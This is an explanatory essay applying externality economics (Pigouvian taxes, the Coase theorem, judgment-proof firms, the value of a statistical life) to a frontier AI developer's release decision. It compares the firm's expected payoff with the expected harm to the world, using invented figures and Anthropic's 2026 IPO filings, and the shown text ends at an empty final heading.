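# Externalities in frontier AI development: comparing a developer's expected payoff with the expected harm to the world

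## Externalities, expected value and limited liability

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems in existence, so only a handful of companies can be frontier developers at any time. Each of them has to decide whether to release a new model once it is finished. If the release goes well, the company earns money and many other people benefit too. If it leads to a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call these effects on other people externalities. They have studied them for about a century, mostly in cases of smoke, noise and river pollution, and their tools can be used to compare what a release is worth to the company with what it is worth to the world.

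### Externalities and Pigou's tax

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it and who neither paid nor were paid for it. Suppose a factory earns its owner $100,000 a year by burning cheap coal, and the soot costs the families downwind $150,000 a year in laundry, repainting and doctors' bills. The owner doesn't have to pay for this damage, so the factory keeps running, even though the town as a whole is $50,000 a year worse off than if it closed.

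The British economist Pigou used factory smoke as a stock example in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He wrote that smoke in large towns "inflicts a heavy uncharged loss on the community", including damage to buildings and vegetables and the cost of extra lamps. He proposed that the state tax activities that do uncharged harm and subsidise those that do unpaid good. In the example above, a tax equal to the damage would cost the owner $150,000 a year for as long as the soot continued. The owner would have to close unless there was a cheaper way to stop the soot. If a filter cost $60,000 a year, the owner would fit it, avoid the tax and still make $40,000. Economists call this kind of tax a corrective or Pigouvian tax.

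Benefits that a developer isn't paid for matter as much here as harms it isn't charged for. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important example of such benefits, because inventors often can't patent or hide what they find, and the reward soon passes to the public through lower prices. A useful AI model can work the same way, because its developer will rarely collect everything the model is worth to other people.

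*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) defines externalities much as above, as uncompensated costs to third parties that market prices do not reflect, and includes catastrophic risk among the AI harms it reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to spend money on safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Its small-scale example is an AI system that people use to make sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, which is not reflected in the cost of developing the system.

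### Coase's reply, and why bargaining fails here

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) challenged the view, which most economists had held for forty years, that externalities call for government action. He argued that this view overlooks the harm done by preventing an externality. Smoke harms the neighbours, but banning it harms the factory, and the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He also argued that the parties can often reach that result by themselves, regardless of who is legally liable.

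The central example is a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three steers destroy six. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs $3. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money by keeping it. In both cases the steer is worth keeping only if it earns more than $3, so the law changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

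This result, now known as the Coase theorem, depends on some strong assumptions, which Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2020) list in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*. Among other things, the parties must know each other's gains and losses, and striking the bargain must cost nothing. People bargain well when the assumptions roughly hold. In a 1982 laboratory experiment that the review describes, small groups with full information and one person in control reached the best joint outcome in 89.5% of 114 decisions. Bargaining can also work outside the laboratory. In 2002, after health concerns about fly ash from its coal plant, American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, and the 221 remaining residents left. The company paid the homeowners well above the market price, although their lawyers had threatened to sue.

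A frontier AI developer could not do the same, because the people at risk number in the billions. Deryugina and colleagues note that the theorem strictly holds only for two parties. With more, each person is tempted to let the others pay. Bargaining can fail even in small groups. Among oil companies drawing on a shared field, four or five could negotiate an agreement, ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and more than twelve could not agree on anything. Some of the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm are also not yet born, so they cannot sign a contract or pay anyone to be careful.

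Governments might bargain on behalf of the people at risk, as they have done in a similar case. In 1972 France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands agreed to pay a French state-owned potassium mine to put less salt into the Rhine. The Netherlands, which suffered the damage downstream, covered 34% of the cost. The negotiations worked, although the Dutch at one point recalled their ambassador to France. But salt is easy to measure, whereas nobody can verify before a release how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Tests may only narrow the range of estimates. A good outcome doesn't settle the matter afterwards either, since a release with a 6% risk will go well 94 times out of 100. If a developer puts the risk at one in a thousand and a government puts it at one in ten, they have very little they can both verify on which to base a contract.

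In the same article, Coase recognized that bargaining has costs, including those of finding the other parties, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that people keep to it. He thought direct regulation might well work better where smoke affects many people. But he also warned that regulation has its own costs, and that a market's failure does not prove that a government would succeed.

### Expected value

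Unlike soot, which falls every day, a catastrophe may never happen. Economists weigh uncertain outcomes using expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A bet that pays $10 nine times in ten and costs $50 one time in ten has an expected value of 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $50 = $4. This is the average gain per round over many rounds.

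Expected value is the natural place to start, because it puts a likely gain and an unlikely loss on one scale. But a company may face a very large gamble only once, and a cautious person might then want to give the worst outcome extra weight.

The expected value of a decision depends on whose gains and losses are counted. A developer's expected payoff includes only those of the company and its owners, while the expected value to the world includes those of everyone the decision affects, including the company. Both calculations use the same outcomes and probabilities and differ only in the amounts gained or lost.

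### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

A developer's potential losses differ from the world's partly because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they have invested in a company. If a court orders the company to pay damages, the victims can collect from the company's assets but, except in rare cases, not from the shareholders' houses and savings. New York passed the first modern law of this kind in 1811, and England followed in 1855. The rule made it far easier to finance large enterprises, since people could invest without risking everything they owned. Lenders and suppliers have little cause for complaint because they know the shareholders' liability is limited and can charge more for the risk, but someone whom the company injures by accident never had the chance to negotiate.

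Even without limited liability, no one can pay more than they have. A person or company is judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay for the harm it has caused. Shavell (1986) worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have. If the chance of the larger accident is one in ten, the victims' expected loss is $10,000, but the injurer's expected penalty is $3,000. A self-interested injurer will ignore the other $7,000.

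Shavell concluded that people in this position may take too little care, and may also do things they should not do at all. The second conclusion is the one relevant to a decision to release. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions, because the most it can lose is $100 million. Managers who are neither reckless nor dishonest could make this decision by counting only the company's own gains and losses.

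Even a very rich company can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, if the harm is large enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier AI companies would be judgment-proof at damages of about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. A company worth hundreds of billions could pay that and survive, but it could not pay for a large enough disaster. Schuett and colleagues warn that some of the costs that frontier AI imposes on others may exceed what developers can compensate.

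### The decision and the invented case

In this example, a developer has just finished a model and can either release it now or wait, perhaps to test it more, and possibly release it later. Waiting counts as zero, so every figure below measures the difference that releasing now would make. To keep the arithmetic simple, either nothing goes wrong or there is a catastrophe, although real releases can also go somewhat badly.

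The figures are invented. They describe no actual company or model, and their only merit is that they are round.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Gf | Gain to the firm if nothing goes wrong | $50 billion |
| Gw | Gain to the world if nothing goes wrong, the firm's gain included | $250 billion |
| A | The most the firm can lose | $500 billion |
| H | The world's loss in a catastrophe | $5 trillion |
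| p | Probability of catastrophe that the release adds | 6% |

Since Gw includes Gf, the rest of the world gains $200 billion if all goes well. Some of that goes to customers, for whom the model is worth more than they pay, and some to people who never deal with the company. A is everything the company and its owners have at stake in it: cash, equipment and whatever investors would have paid for its future profits. H is the monetary value of the deaths, injuries and property damage in a very large disaster, though one far short of human extinction.

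p is only the probability of catastrophe that the release adds. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% when the developer holds the model back and 8% when it releases the model, then p is 6%, because the 2% risk exists either way.

Any damages a court awards are not part of the world's loss, because they only move money from the firm to the victims. Suppose the catastrophe does $5 trillion of harm to people outside the company, and the company hands over all of its $500 billion. The victims are then $4.5 trillion worse off and the company is $500 billion worse off, so the world has lost $5 trillion, just as it would have if the company had paid nothing. Damages matter a great deal to the firm's sum, where they are part of A, but they cancel out in the world's sum. If the catastrophe wrecked the company's own data centres, however, that would be a real loss, and H would include it.

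With these numbers, the company could lose $500 billion, which is ten times what it stands to gain and the full value of its owners' stake. It faces the same 6% risk as everyone else. Self-interest might therefore be expected to make it careful enough to protect everyone. The question is whether a developer that counts only its own gains and losses, and counts them correctly, would make the same choice as someone who counted the whole world's.

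## Calculating the developer's expected payoff

### What the company gains by releasing now

The developer's gain from releasing its model now, Gf, is how much more it would gain by releasing now than by waiting if nothing went wrong. Suppose a release today would add $120 billion to the value of the company and a release in six months would add $70 billion. Gf is then $50 billion, because the company could get the other $70 billion by waiting. What it has already spent on training the model doesn't count, since waiting won't bring that money back.

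A $50 billion gain from avoiding a six-month delay is large relative to a leading developer's revenue. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. If a company of that size lost half its sales for six months because of a delay, its revenue would fall by about $17 billion at the third-quarter rate, and its profit by less. The rest of a $50 billion gain would have to come from later years, for example from customers who choose a supplier now and stay with it.

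Delaying a release can also be expensive in itself. In October 2026 Anthropic published a Form S-1, the document a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of the company's agreements for computing power require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company with contracts like these may pay for computing power it has little use for while it holds a model back. Anthropic also tells investors that delaying or restricting a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position and its relations with customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

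### What it could lose

In a catastrophe, the company could lose its cash, equipment, reputation and future sales. The share price already includes the value of these, so adding the value of the shares to them would count the same losses twice. Suppose a company has $100 billion in cash, no debts, and customers whose future business is worth $400 billion in profit. Investors will pay about $500 billion for all of its shares. If the company loses the cash in lawsuits and the customers leave, the owners lose $500 billion, not $1 trillion.

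EconoTimes reports that Anthropic lists legal liability, regulatory costs and lost customer trust among the ways a severe AI incident could hurt it. The company also says that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's models were not to blame (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A developer would not avoid losses from incidents involving other developers' models by holding back its own, so the calculation excludes those losses and counts only the risk that the release adds.

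The lawsuits that AI companies have faced so far are small by comparison. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. The company also has uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses with no upper limit, though in practice it can pay no more than it owns.

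### What keeps the loss down

Limited liability and insolvency cap the loss at A, however much harm the catastrophe does, but the owners may hope to lose even less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, lists "charity hazard", the prospect of a government bailout or subsidy, among the things that distort how much care companies take. This prospect limits what a company expects to lose. A bailout helps the owners only if it leaves them something, and past rescues differ on this. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company, leaving the old shareholders about a fifth. General Motors' old shareholders got nothing from its 2009 rescue.

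Suppose the owners of the invented company believe there is a 50% chance of a rescue that would save $200 billion of their $500 billion. Their expected loss in a catastrophe is then $400 billion. This belief can affect the decision even if nobody has promised them a rescue.

### The formula and the break-even probability

If the probability of catastrophe is p, the probability that nothing goes wrong is 1 − p. The company gains Gf in the good case and loses A in the bad one, so its expected payoff is:

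payoff = (1 − p) × Gf − p × A

With the invented figures and no prospect of a bailout, the developer's expected payoff is 0.94 × $50 billion − 0.06 × $500 billion = $47 billion − $30 billion = $17 billion. Because this is positive, a company that counts only its own gains and losses will release the model.

The break-even probability is the value of p at which the payoff is exactly zero. There, the expected gain equals the expected loss:

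(1 − p) × Gf = p × A

Adding p × Gf to both sides gives Gf = p × (Gf + A), and dividing by the bracket gives:

break-even p = Gf / (Gf + A)

The invented company's break-even probability is 50/550, or about 9.1%. It will release the model if it puts the risk below that and hold it back if it puts the risk above. If the owners expect the bailout described above, A falls to $400 billion and the break-even probability rises to 50/450, or 11.1%.

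H, the world's loss in a catastrophe, does not appear in either formula. The table shows how the company's calculation of its expected payoff changes as H grows, if courts make the company pay for all the harm until its $500 billion runs out and it loses nothing else.

| Harm done by the catastrophe | What the company loses | Company's expected payoff at p = 6% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
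| $100 billion | $100 billion | +$41 billion | 33.3% |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | +$17 billion | 9.1% |
| $5 trillion | $500 billion | +$17 billion | 9.1% |
| $50 trillion | $500 billion | +$17 billion | 9.1% |

The company takes harm into account only up to $500 billion, which affects its spending on safety as well as its decision to release. If an emergency shutdown system could cut the damage from a catastrophe from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, the system would save the world $4 trillion, but the company would lose $500 billion either way, so it has no financial reason to pay for the system.

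The break-even probability depends on the size of A relative to Gf. Here A is ten times Gf, so the company accepts any risk below one in eleven. If it had $1 trillion at stake and the same $50 billion to gain, its break-even probability would be 4.8% and it would hold the model back. If it were in trouble and had only $50 billion left to lose, it would accept any risk below 50%. A rich company is therefore safer than a failing one, provided that its potential gain has not grown as fast as its potential loss.

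The company calculates its payoff using its own estimate of p. If it estimates 6% and the true figure is 12%, its real expected payoff is $44 billion − $60 billion, or −$16 billion, and the release is a bad bet even for its own shareholders. Some critics of the externality argument think that this kind of ignorance is the greater danger with AI. The remedy for it is better information, whereas a company that estimates the risk correctly and still releases at 6% needs a different incentive.

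### What real companies have at stake

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's market value at that price at roughly $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion, probably because the two reports count different numbers of shares. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. Trout puts the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the low trillions in mid-2025.

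All of these are well above the invented $500 billion. If A were $852 billion and Gf stayed at $50 billion, the break-even probability would be 5.5%. At $1.75 trillion it would be 2.8%. A company that valuable would refuse the invented gamble, which counts against the idea that frontier developers have little to lose. But a company worth three and a half times as much may also gain three and a half times as much from a release, which would bring the break-even probability back to 9.1%. The formula also assumes the company would lose all of A in a disaster. A company that expected to keep half its value would accept more risk.

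Victims of a catastrophe could not collect a developer's market value, because most of it is what investors will pay for profits they expect in later years, and the catastrophe could suddenly end those expectations. Market value can also change a lot in a day without a catastrophe. ABC News put Anthropic's value at $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on its first day of trading, about $260 billion more than at the close.

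Anthropic could pay damages mostly from its cash, which stood at $112.4 billion on 30 June 2026, Blake reports. The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although existing shareholders sold some of the shares and kept the proceeds. Even if all the proceeds had gone to the company and it had spent nothing since June, it would have had about $194 billion, which is less than 4% of the $5 trillion of harm in the invented case.

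Victims would also have to compete with Anthropic's other creditors. According to Blake, Anthropic has committed to roughly $450 billion of cloud computing over the next decade. Mills reports that the company warns that missing some of its obligations could put it in default on others, and lenders could then demand early repayment. In a bankruptcy, lenders with collateral would generally be paid from it first, and people with injury claims would share whatever was left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

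Anthropic's reported losses matter less here because most of them come from an accounting charge. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was this charge. It reflects the rising value of convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares, and no cash left the company. The remaining $8.3 billion is closer to what the company lost by running its business during those six months.

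To test whether companies were judgment-proof, Trout used a $20 billion liability, which he based on the limits of insurance rather than on an estimate of how much harm an AI system might do. The largest policies for accidents and liability, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions, and he thinks no company's combined cover exceeds $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions, so he thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt any of them.

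He expected the same bill to make start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere insolvent. Most of what they own is algorithms, brand names and the knowledge of their staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. The staff can leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce non-compete agreements. He put Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, in this group, but thought it might be able to raise the money if its investors did not panic. He was unsure about OpenAI for the same reason.

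That part of the comparison is out of date. Anthropic's cash in June 2026 was more than five times the $20 billion, so it could have paid without asking investors for money. It now belongs with the companies that pass the test, although the harm in the hypothetical catastrophe is 250 times as large.

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also tells investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). These warnings are weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves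 from shareholder lawsuits and so have reason to include even unlikely ones. The warnings are better evidence that Anthropic knows the harm from a disaster could exceed both its insurance and its own ability to pay.

The section of the S-1 that contains them is 93 pages long, by Ortutay's count. Its purpose is to tell investors what could hurt their investment, so it includes human extinction as a risk to shareholders.

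### Whether executives would risk their own lives

An AI system that killed everyone would kill the developer's executives and shareholders too. The objection is that, if they are rational and well informed, they already have enough reason to avoid a release that could do this, so outsiders don't need to give them another.

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that people who strongly prefer humanity to survive can still have two reasons to take the risk. The first is an externality. Most of the harm from extinction falls on others, so a person's own share may be small enough to accept. The second is a coordination problem. Someone who believes that others will use dangerous systems anyway will think that refusing to do so prevents little harm.

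One of her examples concerns a person who must decide whether to deploy the largest model so far or try to stop the project. The person thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. Stopping the project would badly damage their career. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. To them, a 1% risk to humanity's future is therefore an expected loss of less than a tenth of a career, so they deploy the model.

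In another example, someone can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. They believe that relying on AI is slowly taking power away from humanity, and they mind this, but their one purchase adds so little to the problem that they choose the AI lawyer.

The break-even formula works for a person as well as for a company. Suppose an executive will gain $20 million if a release goes well and values their own life at $100 million, meaning they would give up $1 million to avoid a 1% chance of death. If a catastrophe would certainly kill them, their break-even probability is 20/(20 + 100), or 16.7%. At the invented risk of 6%, the release is worth $18.8 million − $6 million, or $12.8 million, to them, without counting the deaths of eight billion other people.

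A risk of 16.7% is one in six. Someone who would accept $1 million for a 1% risk might well refuse $20 million for a risk that large, because the price people put on small risks need not hold for large ones. The example also leaves out everyone the executive loves. If they value the lives of five relatives as highly as their own, the loss rises to $600 million and the break-even probability falls to 3.2%, so they will refuse to release at 6%. The objection therefore has some force. Fear for oneself and one's family can stop a release that would be in the company's financial interest, especially if the person deciding is already rich and has little use for another $20 million.

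Self-preservation gives the people in charge much less reason to prevent a disaster that they would survive. The executives would most likely survive the hypothetical catastrophe, for example. Not everyone who runs an AI company sees the technology only as a threat to their life, either. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure the diseases of old age may think they are more likely to die if it comes late, and may accept a high risk for that reason.

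### What public-benefit status and conviction change

Some developers have a legal duty to consider more than their shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' financial interests against other aims. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists two of these: the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders sue a company for neglecting this duty, so the people at risk cannot enforce it.

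Whether the company releases the model depends on how much it cares about other people's gains and losses. If the invented release goes well, the rest of the world gains $200 billion, and in a catastrophe it loses $4.5 trillion. Suppose the company values each dollar that others gain or lose at ten cents. Its possible gain rises from $50 billion to $70 billion, and its possible loss from $500 billion to $950 billion. The break-even probability of catastrophe falls from 9.1% to 6.9%. At a 6% risk, the company's expected payoff falls from $17 billion to $8.8 billion, so it still releases the model. It would hold back only if it valued others' dollars at about 21 cents or more.

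If the catastrophe is bigger, even a little concern for others greatly lowers the break-even probability. With H at $50 trillion, it would be about 1.3% for the company that counts each dollar of others' losses as ten cents, and still 9.1% for a purely self-interested one.

Who makes the decision also matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose and remove a majority of its directors. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, through a special share that pays them nothing. These arrangements make it easier for the company to give up profit, if the people in charge want to. But before the shares went on sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for them because of the company's public-benefit duty.

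Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This is above the invented company's 9.1%, but Amodei's estimate covers all AI, whoever builds it, whereas p is only the risk that one release adds. A person can therefore believe that AI is very dangerous and that their own company's next model barely changes the danger.

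Conviction sometimes changes what a company does. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). Such a delay gives up some of Gf, but it may also protect part of A because, as Ortutay points out, Anthropic sells to businesses partly on its reputation for safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the decision came from concern for other people and how much from business interest.

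## Calculating the expected value to the world

The expected value to the world includes the gains and losses of everyone the release affects, including customers, rival companies, workers whose jobs the model takes over, and people who have never heard of it. The company's shareholders are included too, but they count no more than anyone else. Because a catastrophe could harm people anywhere, the sum covers every country, although a national government might leave foreigners out of its own calculation.

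The formula is the same as the company's, except that the world's gain, Gw, replaces Gf and the world's loss, H, replaces A:

value to the world = (1 − p) × Gw − p × H

With the invented figures, the release's expected value to the world is 0.94 × $250 billion − 0.06 × $5 trillion = $235 billion − $300 billion = −$65 billion. The release will probably go well, but on average it leaves the world $65 billion worse off than waiting would.

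Setting this to zero and solving for p, as before, gives:

break-even p = Gw / (Gw + H)

The release breaks even for the world when the risk, p, is 250/5,250, or 4.76%. At a 6% risk, the world is better off if the developer waits. At 3%, the release has an expected value to the world of $92.5 billion, so waiting would be a mistake. The formula takes p as given, but estimating p is itself a hard problem.

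Adding up dollars treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, but an extra $100 matters far more to a poor family than to a rich shareholder. If the gains went mainly to rich people and the losses fell mainly on poor ones, −$65 billion would understate the harm.

### What benefits to include

Gw, like Gf, measures only the difference that releasing now makes. If releasing the model now instead of later would help chemists find a drug in March rather than September, Gw includes only the value of having the drug six months earlier. Profits that rivals lose reduce Gw.

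A company's profits appear in its accounts, but most of the other benefits don't, so economists have to estimate them. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the total value of innovation since the Second World War. He estimated that they keep about 7% of the value at first, and that their extra profits then shrink. Most of the rest reaches customers through lower prices.

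The invented company keeps a much larger share than this, $50 billion of the $250 billion. If its $50 billion were only 2.2% of the total, Gw would be about $2.3 trillion. The release would then be worth about $1.8 trillion to the world even at a 6% risk, and the break-even probability would rise from 4.76% to 31%. Someone who looks only at the danger could therefore badly misjudge whether the release benefits the world.

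But dividing a developer's profit by 2.2% can also give a Gw that is far too high. Nordhaus's figure is an average over many innovations and several decades, and some of what a developer earns by releasing early is profit taken from its rivals. Suppose $40 billion of the company's $50 billion profit would otherwise have gone to other AI companies. Only the remaining $10 billion comes from anything new, and dividing that by 2.2% gives a Gw of about $455 billion and a break-even probability of 8.3%.

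Between 1995 and 2000, the value of American technology companies rose by about $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that this rise would make sense if the companies could keep 90% of the value they created, about forty times the share he estimated. If the invented company kept 90%, Gw would be only $56 billion and the break-even probability would be 1.1%. Investors who pay very high prices for AI developers today may also be hoping for a large share, and a larger share leaves less of the benefit for everyone else.

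### How to value deaths

To express the deaths in H as money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The R Street Institute, a think tank, quotes a US Department of Transportation example in which someone will pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life in this example. The department now uses $14.2 million. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts used a person's future earnings instead, which put almost no value on preventing a retired person's death.

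The value of a statistical life describes what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Most people would give everything they own to escape certain death, and the EPA, the US environmental regulator, stresses that it does not put a price on any individual's life.

The method has recently become controversial. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other techniques. Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the agency thought such figures suggested more certainty than the evidence justified. Economists rejected this reasoning in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, which defends the value of a statistical life as the best available method. The figures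 are uncertain, as the EPA says, but a calculation that leaves deaths out values them at zero, which is surely further from the truth than any of the usual estimates.

If a life is valued at $10 million, the invented H of $5 trillion accounts for 500,000 deaths and no other damage. At $1 million a life, it accounts for 5 million deaths, fewer than Covid-19 caused. An AI catastrophe could be far worse.

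Suppose the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people. If each life is valued at $1 million, H is $8 quadrillion. The $1 million value is a tenth of the American figure of $10 million, a deliberately cautious choice because most of the world's people are poorer than Americans and can spend less on safety. The break-even probability is then $250 billion divided by $8 quadrillion, or about 1 in 32,000. At the American figure, it would be about 1 in 320,000.

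These odds are easier to judge for one person. Shared equally, Gw comes to $31 for everyone on Earth. Someone whose statistical life is valued at $1 million would accept at most a 1 in 32,000 chance of dying in exchange for $31. At the same valuation, a 6% risk of death is equivalent to losing $60,000, and they would still receive only $31 for taking it.

### How much safety is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) used the value of a statistical life to work out how much the United States should spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone. He assumed that companies will develop advanced AI in any case, so he didn't ask whether they should release it, but the price he puts on risk applies to that question too.

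At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per American (about $85,000). The value can be that high because avoiding the risk protects all the years a person has left, perhaps forty or more. Jones suggests that if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income every year to reduce it could be appropriate.

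If a release carries a 0.01% risk, or 1 in 10,000, avoiding that risk is worth $1,000 to each American at Jones's figure. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $340 billion, more than the hypothetical release would bring the whole world.

Jones compares the danger from AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The country gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response, mostly because people stayed at home and spent less. If a 0.3% risk justified that, a 1% risk from AI might justify a good deal more. He admits that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier study, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would be willing to give up 28% of a year's output to avoid the pandemic, assuming a death rate of 0.44%.

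Willingness to pay is not enough to justify spending, because the money also has to work. Jones's model therefore describes a typical person who divides their income between consumption now and safety measures that make them more likely to be alive later. The best division is the one at which the last dollar does equal good either way. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this happens when:

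s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones starts with a cautious 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of the average American's consumption. Multiplying gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so even these low figures justify spending almost 2% of national output.

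The full model starts from a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Half of that risk is beyond anyone's control, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Since the true values are unknown, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values.

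| | Counting only people alive now | Counting one future generation too |
|---|---|---|
| Best yearly spending, main assumptions | 15.8% of output | 29.5% of output |
| Best yearly spending, average of all runs | 8.1% of output | 18.4% of output |
| Runs in which the best choice is to spend nothing | 33% | 15% |

Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or safety measures barely reduce it. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1% and everything else stayed the same, the best amount to spend in the model would be zero. Economists have decades of evidence on what people pay to avoid death, but almost none on how much AI risk a billion dollars removes. Jones chose his figures for that risk reduction because they seemed plausible, so his 15.8% is much less certain than his $100,000.

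### Growth, longer lives and the risk worth taking

A fixed price per unit of risk works badly when the possible gain is enormous. If AI made everyone ten times richer, an extra dollar would mean less to them, and staying alive would be worth more dollars. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones dealt with this by measuring welfare directly. He asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year.

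The expected value to the world depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. When gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so welfare approaches a ceiling.

Jones fits his scale to American evidence that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With gamma at 2, a year of life at today's standard of living scores 6, and a year with unlimited wealth scores only 7. Adding up all future years, with less weight on later ones, gives a score of 325 for a future with ordinary growth and 341.7 for one with 10% growth. The gamble breaks even when (1 − risk) × 341.7 = 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even unlimited wealth from the first day would score only 350, which would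 raise the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%.

Longer lives change the result much more than extra wealth, which makes each year of life only slightly better, because they add whole years worth 6 or 7 each. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, people would live 200 years on average instead of 100. The future would then score 458, and the acceptable risk would be 29%.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Acceptable risk, 10% growth | Acceptable risk, 10% growth and half the death rate |
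|---|---|---|
| Slowly (gamma close to 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (gamma = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (gamma = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found an even wider spread. In one of their cases, with 30% growth, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 69% when gamma is 1 and about 1 in 140,000 when gamma is 2. The second figure is far below Jones's because, on their welfare scale, people today already have nearly all the welfare that consumption can provide, so growth can add almost nothing. Jones's figure is probably the better guide because his scale fits what people pay for safety.

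These percentages are the risk someone might accept in exchange for everything advanced AI could ever bring. Releasing one model six months early brings only a small part of that, so the percentages are not limits for a single release. They also come from comparing AI now with no AI at all, and Jones points out that it may be better to wait until the risk has fallen.

### Counting only people alive today

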